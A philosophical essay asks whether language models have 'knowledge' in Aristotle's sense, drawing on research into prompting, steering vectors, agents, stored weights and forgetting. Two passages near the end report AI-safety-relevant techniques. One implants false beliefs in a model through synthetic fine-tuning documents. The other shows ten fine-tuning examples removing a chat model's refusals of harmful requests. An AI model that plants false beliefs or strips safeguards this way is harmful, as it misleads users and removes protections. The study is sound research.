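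### What the test cannot tell

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their test measures only behaviour, so it cannot separate two abilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions. Their example is understanding what words mean and being sensitive to statistics about which words occur together. If the second could produce every answer that the first could, no series of questions would tell them apart. Researchers might have to look inside the model instead, and even then philosophers would disagree about what to look for.

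The test is also hard to apply to some tasks. In translation, almost any change to a sentence might require a different translation, so there may be no harmless changes to try. With a problem that may have been in the training data, it is unclear how much rewording would make a memorised answer useless.

Philosophers have also objected to the simple version of the conditional with cases in which a person would succeed if she tried but is unable to try. Harding and Sharadin consider a model whose later training works so well that nothing can get it to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that it has lost the ability. One possible repair they mention is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. For a language model, that would mean having a reasonable probability of producing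 the relevant text. The ability would then depend partly on how probable the right sort of opening is, which a cue can change.

The definition captures Aristotle's requirement that success not be due to chance. It also allows for someone who has an ability but isn't using it, and it excludes cases where another person's suggestion contains the answer. It does not require understanding why the answer is true, so it does not settle the dispute with Menuge and Tabaczek.

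The definition also fails to separate knowledge from guidance, which matters more for comparing a base model with an RL model. Suppose a prompt explains Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor to a model that has never encountered it. The model follows the instructions and gets every example right. Its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so it passes the test. Since the definition treats the prompt as a background condition, it implies that the model could find greatest common divisors all along. But by the same reasoning, a child who can follow a textbook could do geometry before opening it, and Aristotle's distinction between the child and the geometer would disappear.

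Harding and Sharadin might accept this result, because one of their aims is to help people find out how models can be dangerous, and a model that becomes dangerous after reading a page of instructions is a concern. For Aristotle's purposes, however, the background conditions must not include teaching. He requires the grammarian to work from the knowledge in himself, and a prompt that explains the method supplies some of that knowledge from outside the model. An opening cue such as "Okay" meets his requirement much better, since it contains no mathematics.

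## Whether a model can use its ability without being prompted

A literate person can read when she wishes, if nothing outside her prevents it. A language model does nothing until a program gives it input, and the model usually doesn't produce that input itself. If Aristotle's condition excludes everything that cannot act without input, no model has knowledge in the way a sleeping geometer does, however well it answers.

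The condition is that the knower can use her knowledge if she wishes to. A thing without wishes can never violate this condition, so a stone meets it as well as a model does. Harding and Sharadin avoid this problem by replacing the wish with "trying", in a sense that requires no intentions. Aristotle's works suggest that a prompt could also be compared to a colour that someone sees, a doctor's decision to heal, or the removal of an obstacle.

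### The prompt as an object of perception

In *On the Soul* II 5, Aristotle says that we can think when we wish but can see only when an object is present, yet he still counts sight as a complete ability. So a model that needs a prompt may still have a complete ability, unlike a child who has yet to learn geometry.

*Complete Passive Activity* (Roreitner 2025), a chapter on this text, explains how perceiving can depend on an object and still be the full use of an ability. Wood needs a flame to start burning, but then it burns without the flame. A perceiver needs the object for as long as she perceives it, and her perceiving is always of that object. Burning also consumes the wood, whereas seeing leaves the power of sight unchanged. *De anima ii 5 on the Activation of the Senses* (Bowin 2012) takes Aristotle's chapter to explain how an object brings a sense into use, not what the perceiver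 then experiences. If that is right, we can compare a prompt with a visible object without deciding whether a model experiences anything.

A prompt is to a model much like what a visible object is to sight. The computer uses the whole text so far, including the question, to calculate every new token, so the question keeps affecting the model until the answer ends. The answer is about the question, and producing it leaves the weights unchanged. On this reading, a base model could have a complete ability to reason but, as with eyesight, need something external in order to use it, whereas a geometer can use their knowledge at will.

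However, the comparison weakens as the answer gets longer. Olmo-3-7B's answers with the opening cue ran to thousands of tokens, while a school problem might take a hundred. By the end, the model has written nearly all the text it works from, whereas an eye doesn't produce what it sees. Roreitner also points out that Aristotle describes thinking, like perceiving, as a way of being acted on. So the important difference between thinking and perceiving may be where their objects come from.

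Researchers can test this by running a model without giving it a subject. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) says that base models can start from an empty string, and that their output should then reflect what pre-training made likely. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave sixteen models openings that named no subject, such as "Actually," or a few punctuation marks. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their outputs and mathematics in 24.6%. In one output, a model described a competition problem about the cheapest route through a network and planned a program to solve it. Nobody had given the model this problem, so its content must have come from the model, as a geometer's triangles can come from her memory.

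Developers had already trained these models to reason or follow instructions, so the result is weaker evidence about base models. The subjects a model writes about unprompted are also a poor guide to its abilities. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its outputs, but Kwon and Zou note that it is not necessarily worse than the other models on legal tests. Nor does drifting onto a subject show that a model chose it, just as a geometer who murmurs a theorem in her sleep isn't using her knowledge at will.

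### Powers that need a choice

In *Metaphysics* IX 2 and 5, Aristotle distinguishes rational powers from other powers. A hot thing can only heat, but a doctor's knowledge can produce either health or sickness, because understanding health includes understanding its absence. Fire has to burn dry wood when the two meet. If medicine worked like that, a doctor who met a patient would have to cure him and make him ill at the same time. Something else must determine which she does, and Aristotle says it is desire or choice.

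Language models seem to have powers for opposites too. A model that can solve a problem can often also write a plausible wrong solution if the prompt introduces it as a weak student's work. A base model continues whatever text it gets, so the prompt largely determines which solution it writes. The prompt then plays the role of desire, but the desire belongs to the person who wrote it. The base model would be like a doctor's knowledge without the doctor. That would fit the view of Groff and Symons, who doubt that a machine could have a wise person's judgement, because desire and choice are part of how a rational power works.

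Acting of necessity does not make a model like fire, as a critic might claim. A model does have to produce something when a computer runs it on an input. Given the same text, it assigns the same probabilities to the next token, and picking among tokens at random is chance rather than choice. But Aristotle thinks that rational powers also act of necessity once the desire is there. If a doctor wants above all to heal a patient, and the patient is present and in a condition to benefit, she must do it. Aristotle thinks it unnecessary to add "when nothing external hinders it", because a power is a power to act in certain conditions, and those conditions already rule out the hindrances. The doctor differs from fire because she needs a desire before she acts.

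Post-training may give a model something closer to a desire. A post-trained model declines some requests that a base model would continue, and it usually aims at a correct solution unless the prompt asks for a wrong one. The prompt therefore no longer fully determines what the model does. If this standing tendency counts as a desire, post-training supplies something a knower needs besides knowledge.

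The tendency comes from the developers, but that may not matter. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) argues that every autonomous system is driven by a goal its designer set, whether that designer is a programmer or, metaphorically, nature. People don't choose their first desires either. It is less clear that a tendency is enough for a desire, since a stone tends to fall without desiring to.

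### Removing an obstacle

In *Physics* VIII 4, Aristotle asks what moves light and heavy things when they rise or fall by nature. Just as someone who has learned a science uses it at once unless something prevents her, he argues, air rises unless something holds it down. If a stone is holding a wineskin under water, the person who removes the stone is only an accidental cause of the wineskin's rising. Likewise, when a ball bounces off a wall, the thrower, not the wall, is the real cause of its motion.

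If a prompt only removes an obstacle, most of the credit for the reasoning that follows belongs to whatever gave the model its ability, and little to the person who wrote the prompt. This reading of prompts best supports the view that base models are like sleeping geometers, because waking someone also removes an obstacle. It fits opening cues such as "Okay" well, since they keep a model from starting its answer badly but supply none of the mathematics.

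Kwon and Zou's experiment suggests that training models to wait for a user's request may also hide what they would otherwise do. When an opening such as "Let's think step by step." was put into the usual chat format, the models tended to ask what the user wanted to think through. Without that format, they went ahead and wrote about something.

This reading fits a cue better than a whole question, because a question determines which problem the model works on, while removing the stone doesn't affect where the wineskin goes. The wineskin also presses upwards while the stone holds it down, and it is hard to say what similar tendency a base model would have before it receives any text.

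Even if a model fit Aristotle's account of light things perfectly, it would still differ from an animal in an important way. Aristotle denies that light things move themselves, because anything that could do so could also stop itself. Their internal source of motion is only a source of being moved. Roreitner adds that light things are only similar to the knower. Water has to turn into air, a different substance, before it can rise, whereas a pupil remains a human being when she learns.

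A language model can end its answer by producing a special token, but it doesn't always do so. In Kwon and Zou's experiment, 6.8% of the outputs began repeating a phrase, and more than 96% of those kept repeating it until the program's length limit cut them off.

### Knowing when to take a step

An opening cue acts once, but a long solution requires many decisions about what to do next. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a base model could carry out the steps if another model made those decisions. Their term "thinking model" means a model that has learned to reason at length.

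They first collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning from thinking models. A sparse autoencoder sorted these into kinds of step, such as checking a result, setting a smaller goal or going back to try another approach. For each kind of step they then looked for a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes a base model more likely to take that step. A program adds it to the base model's internal activity:

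h′ = h + a vₖ,

where h is the activity, vₖ is the vector for step k and a sets its strength.

In the tests, the base model wrote the answer while the thinking model processed the same text. At each token, a program used the thinking model's activity to detect which kind of step should come next, and steered the base model towards it without changing the base model's weights. The table gives the results on MATH-500. The share of the gap recovered is the gain from steering divided by the thinking model's lead over the base model.

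| Base model | Thinking model | Base score | Steered score | Thinking score | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B, trained by RL | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% | 10.7% |
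| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% | 15.8% |

The 91% is the best result, and steering helped the two smallest models in the table much less. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that the vectors for these models may have been less clean. With Qwen2.5-32B, steering recovered more of the gap to the RL-trained model than of the gap to the distilled one. That makes sense if a teacher's solutions can give a model new steps, as Yue and colleagues found, while RL mostly works with the steps a model already has. On GSM8K, however, steering recovered 58% of the gap to the RL-trained model and 82% of the gap to the distilled one, although both gaps were under four points.

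Venhoff and colleagues conclude that pre-training gives a model most of its ways of reasoning and that RL mainly teaches it when to use them. Their own checks on the 91% result suggest that timing explains only part of it. Besides the vectors for particular steps, they used a general vector fitted to thinking models' reasoning as a whole. The base model scored 76.8% with this vector alone and 77.8% when they also steered it towards steps chosen at random. So choosing the right step at the right time added only about 7 of the 21 points gained. Most of the rest came from the general vector, which acts more like an opening cue to reason in that style.

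They also argue that fifteen vectors contain too little information to supply the answers to hundreds of problems. That is true of the vectors themselves, but the thinking model's activity on each problem determined which vector to use. The program also tried several strengths and kept the token to which the thinking model assigned the highest probability. If the program steers the base model to check its work just after a mistake, it reveals that there is a mistake. The slave in the *Meno* got the same kind of help when Socrates lingered over his wrong answers.

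Is knowing when to take a step part of the ability, or part of the will to use it? In *Metaphysics* IX 5, Aristotle says that a capable thing is capable of something "at some time and in some way". This seems to make timing part of the ability, though he may mean only that a power works just in some conditions. Aquinas, in his commentary, gives the example of a tree that can bear fruit only at a certain time, and a tree doesn't have to judge when that is.

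Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (V 9) that it is easy to know about honey, wine and hellebore, a plant that Greek doctors used as a drug, but that knowing how, to whom and when to give them to produce health is as hard as being a doctor. Whether a doctor treats a patient depends on her desire, but knowing when to give the drug is part of her medical knowledge. Similarly, a geometer can decide whether to work on a proof today, but knowing when to check a result is part of knowing geometry. What these models learned through RL about when to take each step is therefore part of the ability, even if the base model could already take every step. It does not amount to a will to use the ability, because a person still set every problem.

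### Models that set their own tasks

Developers now often run models as agents, which can take many steps after a single instruction. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a user gives the agent a task and the model repeatedly reasons, uses tools such as other programs, reads the results and decides what to do next. It stops when it finishes the task or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of turns or a budget. Without an effective limit, the agent may go on indefinitely.

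In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time as agents, three times each, and told them, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Whenever a model finished a response, a program restarted it and gave it what it had already written. Each run lasted ten cycles. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who mostly just replied.

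In seven of the eighteen runs the agents carried out projects, in four they experimented on themselves, and in seven they wrote philosophy about their own nature. One agent, using OpenAI's o3, began with how ants find food. It then proposed an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave signals that repel other ants, worked out when the method would be stable, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, but it traced through the steps and found four mistakes.

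This looks a lot like exercising knowledge at will. The instruction didn't mention ants, algorithms or mathematics, so the agent chose both the subject and the steps. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* holds that an agent, unlike a merely autonomous system, can develop new goals while pursuing the ones it was given. The o3 agent seems to have done that. Similarly, if a teacher tells a geometer to spend the afternoon however she likes and she decides to prove a theorem, the choice is hers and not the teacher's.

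A thing can move itself even when something outside it triggers the movement. In *Physics* VIII 2, Aristotle allows that an animal's surroundings cause many changes in its body, and that some of these changes stir its thought or desire, which then moves the whole animal. An instruction might affect an agent in a similar way.

However, the agents were not free to do nothing. Szeider also told them in the prompt that they "must proactively choose what to explore", and the program restarted them whether or not they had anything left to do. Aristotle held that a thing that can make itself walk can also make itself not walk. In this respect, the agents were more like the automatic devices in *On the Generation of Animals*, which move once something outside sets their first part going.

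Their choices may also have reflected habit more than desire. All six runs with the two OpenAI models produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider thinks these patterns more likely came from the models' training data and design than from a stable preference. He also ran most of the models with little or no randomness in picking tokens, so some consistency is unsurprising. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), which describes another agent that sets its own tasks, similarly says only that such agents appear to choose their own goals.

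The agents therefore meet part of Aristotle's condition. They can choose what to use an ability on and which steps to take, but they don't decide whether to start, and a program often determines when they stop. The part they meet is substantial if desire matters mainly because it settles which of several things a rational power does, but smaller if a desire must also start the activity.

None of this shows that a base model can use its ability at will, because Szeider's agents all ran on post-trained models. A base model given an empty string might write a proof, but it might just as easily write a recipe. This is good evidence that it lacks a will of its own, but weaker evidence that it lacks the knowledge. A geometer in a deep sleep doesn't wish to do geometry either, but she can form the wish herself when she wakes, whereas a base model still needs a prompt to determine what it does.

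## What stored weights hold while nothing is running

A model waiting for a prompt needs only some text to start. But a model can also sit on a disk for months while no computer runs it, and people still say it can solve competition problems. If they are right, a file of numbers can have an ability that is not being used at all, as the sleeping geometer does.

### On disk, in memory and at work

Getting an answer from stored weights also requires a processor and a program that follows the model's architecture, the plan for which table to apply to which result and in what order. The tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens, has to match the model. With the wrong one, "triangle" might reach the model as the number for "Tuesday". As Harding and Sharadin point out, the core of a language model returns only a score for each token in its vocabulary, so another program has to turn the scores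 into probabilities and pick a token.

| Condition | What is present | What an answer still requires |
|---|---|---|
| File on disk | The weights | Programs, a processor, a prompt and the calculation |
| Loaded and waiting | The weights in memory, the programs and a processor | A prompt and the calculation |
| Computing an answer | All of these, a prompt and temporary results for this problem | The rest of the calculation |

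The temporary results are the model's activations. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes dispositional from occurrent states, a distinction very close to Aristotle's. He believes that Paris is the capital of France even while he is asleep. This belief is dispositional, meaning that it is usually inactive but can become active, whereas judging right now that France has won more medals than Australia is an occurrent state. He says that in a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional states and the activations occurrent ones.

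On this scheme, we should look for first actuality in the weights and second actuality in the activations. But the weights are the same numbers on the disk and in memory, so we can't use the scheme to decide whether a file already has the ability or gets it only when a computer loads it.

Aristotle's argument against the Megarians in *Metaphysics* IX 3 supports the view that a model's abilities persist in its stored file. The Megarians held that a thing can act only while it is acting, which implies that a man stops being a builder whenever he stops building. Yet he can start again at once without relearning the art, so he must have had it all along. The same objection applies to the claim that a model has abilities only while it runs. If a computer runs a model on Monday, shuts down, and runs it again on Friday, the model solves the same sorts of problems with no training in between. Whatever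 explains its success must have survived the shutdown, and only the file and some general-purpose programs did.

The argument proves that the file preserves something the ability depends on, but not that the file has the ability. A recipe also survives from one dinner to the next without having the ability to cook.

### The sleeper, the locomotive and the book

Unlike a stored file, a sleeping geometer is still active. In *On Sleep and Sleeplessness*, Aristotle explains sleep as a result of digestion. Food gives off matter that the body's heat carries upwards, and the matter then turns back, which is why people get drowsy after meals. So the digestion that keeps the geometer alive also keeps her from doing geometry. In *Physics* VII 3, Aristotle adds that she regains the use of her knowledge through a change in her body. The same body sleeps and then does geometry. By contrast, a computer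 loads a model by copying numbers off a disk, and the machine that does the calculating may have had no previous connection with the file.

The inactivity of stored weights may matter less than it seems, because human knowledge can evidently survive a period in which the brain does almost nothing. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient until they can detect no electrical activity in the brain, and patients usually keep what they knew. A follower of Aristotle will answer that the patient is still a living human being, and that the knowledge belongs to her and not to the tissue that preserved it. This is a good answer, but it depends on what sort of thing the patient is rather than on what she is doing.

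*Of God and His Creatures*, Joseph Rickaby's annotated translation of Aquinas, gives a stricter test by explaining first actuality as "being in readiness to act". Rickaby's example is a locomotive with steam up, which reaches second actuality once it is moving. By this test, a loaded model has first actuality, but a file of stored weights doesn't because, like a cold engine, it isn't ready to act.

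However, a sleeping geometer isn't ready to prove anything either, and a drunk one may need hours to recover. Aristotle still says that both have their knowledge, so he can't require the readiness that Rickaby describes. A cold locomotive has all its parts, while the file has no processor. That is a better reason than the delay to treat the file differently, because a crew might need hours to raise steam, whereas a disk that reads two gigabytes a second can deliver a sixteen-gigabyte model in eight seconds.

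A book, like a file of stored weights, has no processor. A copy of Euclid's *Elements* can sit on a shelf for centuries, and someone who can't follow a proof will learn no geometry from it. In chapter 7 of the *Categories*, Aristotle argues that if all animals ceased to exist, there would be no knowledge, though there might still be many objects of knowledge. He mentions squaring the circle as something that may be knowable although nobody yet knows it. On this account, a copy of the *Elements* on an empty planet would still contain truths about triangles, but nobody would know them.

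But the file differs from the book because Euclid's reader has to supply the understanding, while a processor supplies none. It multiplies and adds, and would do so just as well with weights that produced gibberish. Changing the file removes the geometry from the answers, while changing only the processor does not. A person could even do the processor's work without knowing any geometry. A model with eight billion weights needs roughly sixteen billion multiplications and additions for each token, which would take him about 500 years at one per second.

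A record player has no music of its own, and changing the record changes the tune, but a record still can't play the violin. This gives some reason to doubt that stored weights themselves have the abilities they give a model. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a record contains only the performances that somebody put on it, while the weights can be used to produce correct answers to problems that nobody had written when training ended. The weights are more like a complete book of rules for solving geometry problems, similar to the rule book in Searle's Chinese Room. It seems odd to say that the book can solve problems while nobody is following it, and more natural to say that the rules would enable somebody, or something, to solve them. So the file probably contains nearly everything that distinguishes a model that can do geometry from one that can't, while the ability itself belongs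 to a system that can use the file.

### What has the ability

Harding and Sharadin instead treat the model as its weights and architecture, and the tokenizer and hardware as background conditions, like the prompt. Their conditional analysis of abilities concerns what would happen under suitable conditions, so a model can have an ability while nobody is running it. They grant that, strictly speaking, particular hardware does the calculating, and they regard this definition of the model as largely a convention. They adopt it because people rarely make claims about what a model can do on one particular set of chips.

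They also suggest counting a feature as part of the model if researchers keep it the same in every test of that model, and as part of the conditions if researchers vary it. Researchers do vary tokenizers, and Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which a non-standard way of dividing text into tokens improved results on a set of abstract puzzles.

The convention works well for comparing models, but taken literally it implies that a mathematical function has abilities. A function doesn't depend on anyone writing it down. Long before November 2026, some list of numbers defined a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, just as there have always been trillion-digit numbers that nobody has written. If that were enough to have the ability, training would never create abilities, only find functions that already had them. Aristotle's remark about squaring the circle suggests a better description,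 in which the function was there to be found but no one and nothing yet had the ability. Whatever has the ability must at least be a physical copy of the numbers.

Several philosophers have recently asked what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers answers that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. As Congdon (2025) reports the argument in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, the weights are just numbers and can't compute anything until hardware runs them.

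In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) give Chalmers's three reasons for rejecting the model: it is abstract and need not exist anywhere in the world, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different settings that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits it.

These reasons count for less when the question is about an ability. A copy of the weights on a disk is a concrete object. Staying the same through a conversation is an advantage in a settled state, since a geometer remains the same geometer from one problem to the next. Varied behaviour seriously complicates claims about what a model believes or wants, but a model might solve an equation equally well as a polite assistant or as a pirate. Chalmers's argument that numbers don't compute is harder to answer, and it leads back to the running system.

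The running system is hard to identify because a conversation doesn't stay on one machine. Beckmann and Butlin describe a case in which servers in New York, Texas and California handle successive steps. A single chip may also serve many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. Chalmers also allows the model itself to change. His "thread" is a series of instances, each of which continues the conversation from where the previous one left off.

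Congdon points out that a developer could switch between two models at every token in a thread, and he expects the text would still make sense. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they borrowed tokens from an RL model, and the combination solved a wider range of problems than either model did by itself. If abilities belong to the thread, this thread could do things that neither set of weights could do alone. It is reasonable to say this about two people working together, but it makes a thread's abilities a poor guide to what a base model possesses.

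Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks the steps of a conversation share too little beyond the transcript and similar weights for any one thing to persist through them. They reply that the computer also passes on a great deal of its earlier work, by storing internal results for each token that it can use for later ones. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token uses 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss another candidate that Birch rejects, the character that a model simulates in a conversation, which may seem to have a stable psychology of its own.

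If the virtual instance is what has the ability, it can be like a sleeper, for example when it is idle while a user goes to lunch halfway through a problem. But it never learned geometry, because the training ended before it existed. It had the ability from its first moment, much as an animal is born with sight. And between conversations there is no instance to have the ability. A defender of the comparison with the geometer therefore has to choose between a file that was trained but can't calculate and an instance that can calculate but never learned how.

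It may be best to treat the trained weights, the programs and some machine able to run them as one system, and to say that this system keeps the ability between conversations. A loaded model waiting for a prompt is the clearest example. An archived file would then be a preserved part of such a system, from which someone could rebuild the whole.

### Copying the file

In *Categories* 2, Aristotle says that a particular piece of grammatical knowledge is in a subject, by which he means it can't exist apart from that subject. On the usual reading, two people who have learned the same rule of grammar have two pieces of knowledge, just as two white walls have two whitenesses.

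Copied files fit this account fairly well. If a developer copies a model and fine-tunes one copy until it can no longer do geometry, the other copy still can. So each copy had its own state before the fine-tuning, even though all their numbers were the same. Copies are a problem only for someone who thinks that models with the same numbers are a single knower, because that knower would have to both lose its ability to do geometry and keep it.

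Aristotle has no parallel for copying as a way to produce the second state. Copying a file takes seconds and involves no learning, yet the copy is exactly as capable as the original. A pupil has to learn what her teacher knows, because he can't copy his knowledge into her. A deleted model can also be restored exactly if a developer has a spare copy, whereas a geometer's knowledge is lost when she dies, and her pupils have only their own.

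### Whether the state is lasting

Aristotle also requires that knowledge last. In chapter 8 of the *Categories*, he says that even a moderate degree of knowledge is hard to displace without a great upheaval, such as a disease. He adds that people who can't retain what they learn don't have knowledge as a settled state, though they are in a better or worse condition with regard to knowledge.

A file on a disk lasts well, but only because nothing happens to it, and the same is true of a sentence carved in stone. Running the model is not much of a test of endurance either, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Beckmann and Butlin explain that a text of eleven tokens passes through the same weights eleven times, and only the activations and the stored results change. The weights are therefore among the few things in the machine that endure. Menuge is wrong to write in *Powers of the Soul Beyond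 AI* that they are "in constant flux over time", and to take this as a sign that nothing in the machine endures as the same thing.

The real test is further training, but applying it means giving up part of Harding and Sharadin's convention, because if fine-tuning always produces a different model, no model can lose an ability. Aristotle says in *Categories* 5 that the most distinctive mark of a substance is that it can take on contrary qualities while remaining the same thing. To ask whether a model forgets, we likewise have to treat it as something that remains the same model when its weights change. Developers already talk this way when they say they trained a model further.

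Menuge thinks a model would do badly on this test. He quotes Plato's remark in the *Meno* that true opinions run away until a person ties them down by working out the reason. He argues that a student who has followed a proof that modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood will keep the rule even after months of exposure to fallacies. A model that had learned the same rule would soon lose it if someone retrained it on "a barrage of fallacious reasoning".

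Menuge reports no experiment, but with enough retraining his prediction is probably right. Training changes the weights most when the model assigns the text a low probability, as a logical model would to a fallacy. But the comparison with the student is unfair. A student's exposure to fallacies is more like putting them in a model's prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. Retraining alters the weights and looks more like the disease that Aristotle allows as an exception. Menuge could answer that months of reading change a student's brain too, but she can reject a bad argument as she reads it, while the usual training procedure includes no step at which the model could reject the text.

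Even so, some of what a model has learned resists retraining. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each falsehood, they generated supporting documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, then fine-tuned the model on 40,000 of these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. One falsehood was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, which they tested partly by asking the model for smart oven code without mentioning the claim. The model usually adopted plausible falsehoods, applying them in such tasks and defending them through a four-turn debate with another model.

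Falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge were much less secure. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used the law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the claim as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The model's internal activity also differed between such claims and things it had learned in the ordinary way. When Slocum and colleagues put a falsehood in the prompt without changing the weights, the model would use it for a task but often gave it up when challenged. The prompted model is closer to Menuge's student, who reads fallacies but keeps the rule.

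So a fact seems harder to displace when many other facts depend on it, which is a little like Plato's tether. This falls short of what Menuge wants. A model may resist a claim about gravity only because so much of its training text contradicts the claim, not because it has grasped a reason. These were also facts about the world, and a rule of inference might behave differently.

### Masked knowledge and lost knowledge

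Suppose someone did retrain a model on fallacies, and it stopped using modus ponens. The model could have lost the rule, or it could still have it but be unable to use it, like a drunk geometer. Recent work on forgetting in language models makes a similar distinction.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, giving details such as their birthdays and employers. They taught it to answer questions about these people, then trained it on statements about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

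To find out whether the facts had gone, they took the model at different points in this training, briefly retrained it on questions about half of the old facts, and tested it on the other half. The model from step 150 got nearly all of these right, and the model from the end of the training still got 96%. The retraining was not tiny, but it can't have taught the model those answers, since they weren't in it and nobody can work out an invented person's birthday. It could only have restored the model's access to facts that were still in the weights. This makes the result more convincing than most evidence from light fine-tuning, where a model might have worked out an answer or learned a general method.

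Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They think the new training disrupts "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given task. They found a similar pattern in the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on ten examples, repeated ten times, cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training on another ten examples brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence, because refusing is a fairly simple behaviour that ten examples might teach from scratch.

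In a later experiment, described in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose hometowns and other details came from separate lists. They then trained it only on new people whose details came from B's list. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though it was not retrained on any old ones. Recall later declined slowly.

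They explain the collapse with a small mathematical model of memory. Each fact has a key, a list of numbers that the network uses to look up the answer:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1−α) eᵢ.

Here μ is the part all the keys share, such as the wording of a question about hometowns, and eᵢ is the part specific to fact i. The size of the shared part is set by α, which is between 0 and 1. A training step on new fact b changes the network's internal state for old fact a in proportion to the overlap between their keys. The specific parts of two keys barely overlap, so the total overlap is close to α for every pair. If the new answers all come from one list, the changes add up and move the states of all the old facts towards the answers on that list.

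A made-up example shows why this hides a fact without destroying it. Suppose the network scores Boston at 9, Chicago at 6 and Lima at 4 as somebody's hometown, and Boston is right. The network is then trained on new people from a list of cities that includes Lima but not Boston or Chicago, and this adds 6 to the score of every city on the list. Lima now wins with 10, but Boston still beats Chicago by 3, and subtracting the added 6 restores the right answer.

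The recovery depends on a step in the network that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. When the shared shift is large, this step shrinks whatever distinguishes one fact from another. That does no harm while the network is still wrong about each new person. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, so further training reduces it, and the old facts reappear.

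Palit and colleagues tested this explanation by taking the shared shift out of the scores of the model trained on invented people. This eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pre-trained model, on new facts and measured its recall of facts it already knew. Recall fell and then recovered when the new facts were random details about invented people, but kept falling when they were about real products and their manufacturers. They suggest that the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shift stays useful and training never removes it.

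They then removed the strongest single pattern from the change that fine-tuning had made to each table of weights. Most of the old facts came back in both cases, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts, but it did more than undo the fine-tuning. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on the new ones. The edit used no examples of the old facts, so they must still have been in the weights while the model was getting them wrong.

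In these cases the model is more like the drunk geometer than someone who has forgotten. The comparison isn't exact, because wine affects the geometer's body but not her knowledge, whereas fine-tuning changes the same weights that store the facts. This is why a test score can't distinguish the two kinds of failure, and why researchers had to retrain the model or edit its weights to tell them apart.

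Some of the loss was real. When the new people's details came from both lists, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily, with no collapse or recovery. Even when the new details came only from B's list, small changes specific to each old fact accumulated alongside the shared shift. Each old state drifted towards the answers of the new facts whose keys most resembled its own, and removing the shift didn't reverse this. Such facts don't meet Aristotle's standard for a settled state very well, since ordinary learning about other people wore them away.

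There is less evidence about reasoning than about facts. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in sequence, including mathematical reasoning and code completion. Accuracy on a task sometimes dropped to zero and then rebounded while the model trained on others. A way of solving problems might survive further training better than an invented person's birthday, because it has some use in predicting most later text and the birthday has none.
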